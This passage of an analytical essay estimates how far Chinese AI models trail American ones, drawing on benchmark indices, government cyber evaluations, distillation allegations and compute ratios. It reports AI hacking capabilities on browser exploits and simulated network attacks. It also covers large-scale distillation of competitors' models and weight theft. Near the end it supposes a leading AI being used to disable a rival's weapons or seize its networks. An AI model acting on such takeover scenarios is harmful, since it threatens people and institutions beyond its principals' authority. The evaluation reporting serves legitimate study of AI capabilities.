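State money is harder to count. The $138 billion national venture capital fund isn't directly comparable to the $9.3 billion, because it is supposed to operate for 20 years, raise much of its money from local governments and private investors, and cover many technologies besides AI. Spread evenly over 20 years, it comes to about $7 billion a year. The Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan is a five-year commitment that includes loans, which companies have to repay. If a state fund buys shares in a startup, the same money may appear in both the government's announcement and the startup's fundraising total.

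Other support never appears in investment figures. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that some local governments had cut electricity bills for data centers using Chinese chips. The tenfold gap in private money therefore overstates the gap in total resources, but by an unknown amount, because nobody publishes a full count that includes such subsidies, cheap land and tax breaks.

More money would help China build chip factories, but the benefits would take years to arrive. It would do less to get developers more chips soon, because they can't buy chips that nobody will sell them. This limit on supply is also one reason for the spending gap. If Beijing wanted AGI quickly, it could probably achieve more by ordering Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to pool their existing chips than by giving each another $10 billion.

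## How far Chinese models trail and what the gap is worth

Chinese developers have far fewer chips and much less money than American ones, yet since 2023 their best models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Other estimates from 2026 are two months, eight months, 3% and 28%. They differ mostly because they test different things or convert scores into a gap differently.

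### Reading the gap off an index

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To measure the gap on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap was largest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

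A gap measured this way grows by one day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops. The scores Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026 provide an example. On 15 July, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. American models had passed its level in December 2025, so China was seven months behind. The next day, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was about as good as the best American models of early March, and the gap fell to a little over four months. By 1 September it was back to almost six months, because no Chinese company had beaten Kimi K3.

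Kimi K3's score is uncertain. Its 90% range alone is consistent with a gap of about three to five months on the day of release, so a one-month difference between two estimates means very little.

### Why eight points can be four months or seven

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. But the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

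Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that a model has caught up. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This favors open-weight models, since one that is probably a little worse still counts as level. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average gap rose to six months.

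The remaining month or so probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind by date. It was also 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader at the time, which is about five months at 14 points a year. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. That widened the gap to 7.8 points, or 6.6 months, although the gap by date had grown by only three days.

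We can measure the gap in months, by how long ago the United States had models as good as China's are now, or in points, by how much better American models are now. For the first half of 2026, six months is a better central estimate than four, which is close to the smallest gap consistent with the data.

Because progress has become faster, a gap that stays the same in months now leaves Chinese models further behind in ability than it used to. Before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag was worth about 3.5 points. It is now worth about 8.

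### Tests that developers have not seen

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro, which it released in April 2026, was about level with American models from two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind.

CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them were not public. On a public mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 96%, the same as GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating code between programming languages, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On a private set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%.

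CAISI combined these results using a method from the design of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. DeepSeek V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Epoch AI's scores produce almost the same result for DeepSeek V4. The model is 8.5 months behind if any American model with a higher score counts as better, and 6.5 months behind with the one-point allowance, so this rounding rule accounts for two months of the apparent disagreement about it.

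CAISI is part of the US government, which would like American models to be ahead, but it published its method and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set up the model properly. Epoch AI acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers train them harder for the public ones. Epoch's index therefore probably understates the gap, and it would also do so whenever an American company did not release its best model.

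### Hacking

The gap in hacking ability between frontier and open-weight models determines how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model as good as theirs. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. UK AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

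The American models in these comparisons came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. A later test suggests that Chinese developers had not matched those jumps by July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models exploited an average of 20 flaws to run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 did not manage this with any of them.

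Kimi K3 also completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended company if someone gave it initial access. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. But a model only four months behind on a general index could do none of the most dangerous part of this job.

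### Votes and percentages

Kimi K3 looked much stronger when ordinary users judged it. The evaluation company Arena shows people two answers and asks which they prefer. In these votes, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). People may simply have liked its designs, and many everyday requests are too easy to separate the best models.

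Stanford's AI Index for 2026 used votes of this kind to put the American lead at 2.7%. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the ratings are around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and the American model would win about 56% of the votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes.

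Other percentages have a similar problem. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gave index scores of 65 for the American side and 47 for the Chinese, a gap of 28%. A percentage depends on the test and on where its scale starts, which is how the reported gap could grow so much between October and November without a collapse in Chinese AI. None of these figures can be converted into months without more information.

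Ahmed also reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind by Epoch AI's measure, and warns that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens export controls and acts against distillation. So six or seven months is the best general estimate at the end of 2026. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because CAISI's private tests showed a gap where the public tests did not.

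### What copying contributes

Some of China's success comes from distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a developer can use a stronger model to supply answers for a weaker one to imitate, write new practice tasks, remove bad material from training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts. Grading is especially valuable for work that is hard to check, such as converting a program to another language without losing any features. The stronger model runs on its American developer's chips, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free for other uses.

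In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Nathan Lambert estimated that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens.

CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that DeepSeek is thought to have used to train R1, and says each company's share would be larger by "orders of magnitude". But an equal share would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 20 times as much.

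Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they contained roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than it had used for R1. Lambert thought this was too little to make much difference to DeepSeek's next model. The allegation is therefore a good reason to think that copying helped MiniMax and perhaps Moonshot, but it doesn't explain much of DeepSeek's progress.

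These figures cover only what Anthropic detected, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. CNAS argues that well-funded companies probably wouldn't run such campaigns if they gained nothing from them. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how much they gained. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Outsiders don't have the data, and CNAS estimates that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

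The pattern of Chinese strengths and weaknesses does not settle the question either. Chinese models are closer to American ones at science and programming than at abstract puzzles. Scientific and programming skills may be easier to copy, but customers also pay for them, so Chinese developers would probably concentrate on them anyway. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, which would make sense if American models refuse to write attacks and so provide few examples to copy. But Moonshot may instead have put little effort into teaching its model to hack.

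### Turning chips into months

The Institute for Progress estimated that a 16-fold American advantage in computing power should put China about 13 months behind. The actual gap is about half that, so on this estimate copying closes the other half.

A simple calculation gives the same result. Suppose that each year developers use 4.4 times as much computing power for their best models, and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful. Both rates are roughly in line with recent experience. Together they are equivalent to multiplying computing power by about 13 each year. A country with the same methods as the leader but a sixteenth of the computing power would then be log 16 / log 13 ≈ 1.08 years behind, or about 13 months.

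The result depends heavily on the size of the American advantage, which Rhodium Group puts at only about six times.

| US computing power compared with China's | Expected gap | Amount that copying recovers if the actual gap is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 8.4 months | 1.9 months |
| 12 times | 11.6 months | 5.1 months |
| 16 times | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |

If Rhodium is right, distillation shortens China's lag by about two months rather than six, and chips explain most of the gap. American officials who want a much longer lead would then gain little by stopping distillation.

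The calculation also suggests that chip controls add less time to the American lead than the ratios imply. Rhodium expects a sevenfold American advantage in 2027 under loose controls and a twelvefold one under strict controls, but that difference would increase the expected gap only from 9.1 months to 11.6. If the United States gave up half its computing power, it would lose a little over three months, or almost half of its present lead.

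But the calculation assumes that Chinese developers know every method American developers know. They learn many of these methods from American research, so the 13-month estimate already includes some copying. If neither country learned from the other's ideas, the gap would probably be longer. The calculation also compares whole countries, and a Chinese company with an unusually large share of its country's chips could do better than the national average implies.

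### What people in Chinese companies expect

Chinese researchers have disagreed about whether they will catch up. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, where Justin Lin gave his estimate of at most 20%, Z.ai's founder Tang Jie said that the gap might be widening. His pessimism is more credible because his company had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange that week, which gave him a reason to sound confident.

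Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more optimistic. He thought there was quite a high chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within three to five years, because Chinese companies reproduce new discoveries very quickly. But he also saw obstacles, including chipmaking and a shortage of people willing to explore new ideas rather than follow proven ones.

The gap narrowed in the months after Tang spoke. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model was 8.6 points behind in early January and 5.2 points behind when Kimi K3 came out in July. But Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is about as far behind as Chinese models have been on average since 2023, so the narrowing may have been temporary. Yao's argument is a better reason to expect China to stay close than to lead. A company that reproduces discoveries quickly still has to wait for someone else to make them, so to lead, a Chinese developer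 would have to discover something important before anyone else did.

### Whether a lead of months would grow

A seven-month lead would matter much more if AI did most AI research. Suppose automated research made progress 12 times faster. The leader would then make a year's worth of today's progress every month. By the time its rival began to accelerate seven months later, the leader would be ahead by as much progress as now takes seven years. But if the rival then went through the same stages at the same speed, it would still reach each one seven months after the leader.

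Faster research can therefore create an enormous gap in ability even if the lead stays at seven months. The lead would be decisive only if the leader used those months to do something its rival could not undo, such as disabling the rival's weapons or taking over its computer networks.

The gap in time would also grow if China's research accelerated less than America's. This is likely because China has fewer chips, which automated researchers need both to run and to test their ideas. If American developers took six months to complete a stage of research and Chinese developers took a year, a seven-month gap would become 13 months. This is the best argument for expecting a lead to compound, but it applies only while the United States has many more chips.

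Public models showed little sign of such acceleration by the summer of 2026. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, whereas research that kept speeding itself up should eventually make the line curve upward. None of the American models released in July and August scored higher than Claude Fable 5 had in June. But the data end on 1 September, so they cover little of the period in which Amodei reported drastically faster progress. They also leave out models that companies use only internally, where automated research would probably have its first effects.

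Fast copying would make it harder for American companies to widen their lead. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and meets less wind resistance. They can distill American models, adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, and train on the same practice environments at a lower price. Spies could also steal a model's weights. That could close the gap between the two countries' best models overnight, though China would still have fewer chips to run the stolen model on.

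Some of this copying depends on American companies selling access to their best models. A company whose model was speeding up its own research might keep it private, either to protect its advantage or because the model was too dangerous to release. Chinese developers could not distill a model they could not query, so they would lose one of their best ways of keeping up just when the lead mattered most. They might also not know how far behind they were. Theft would then become far more valuable to them, so an American lead might depend as much on the companies' security as on their chips.
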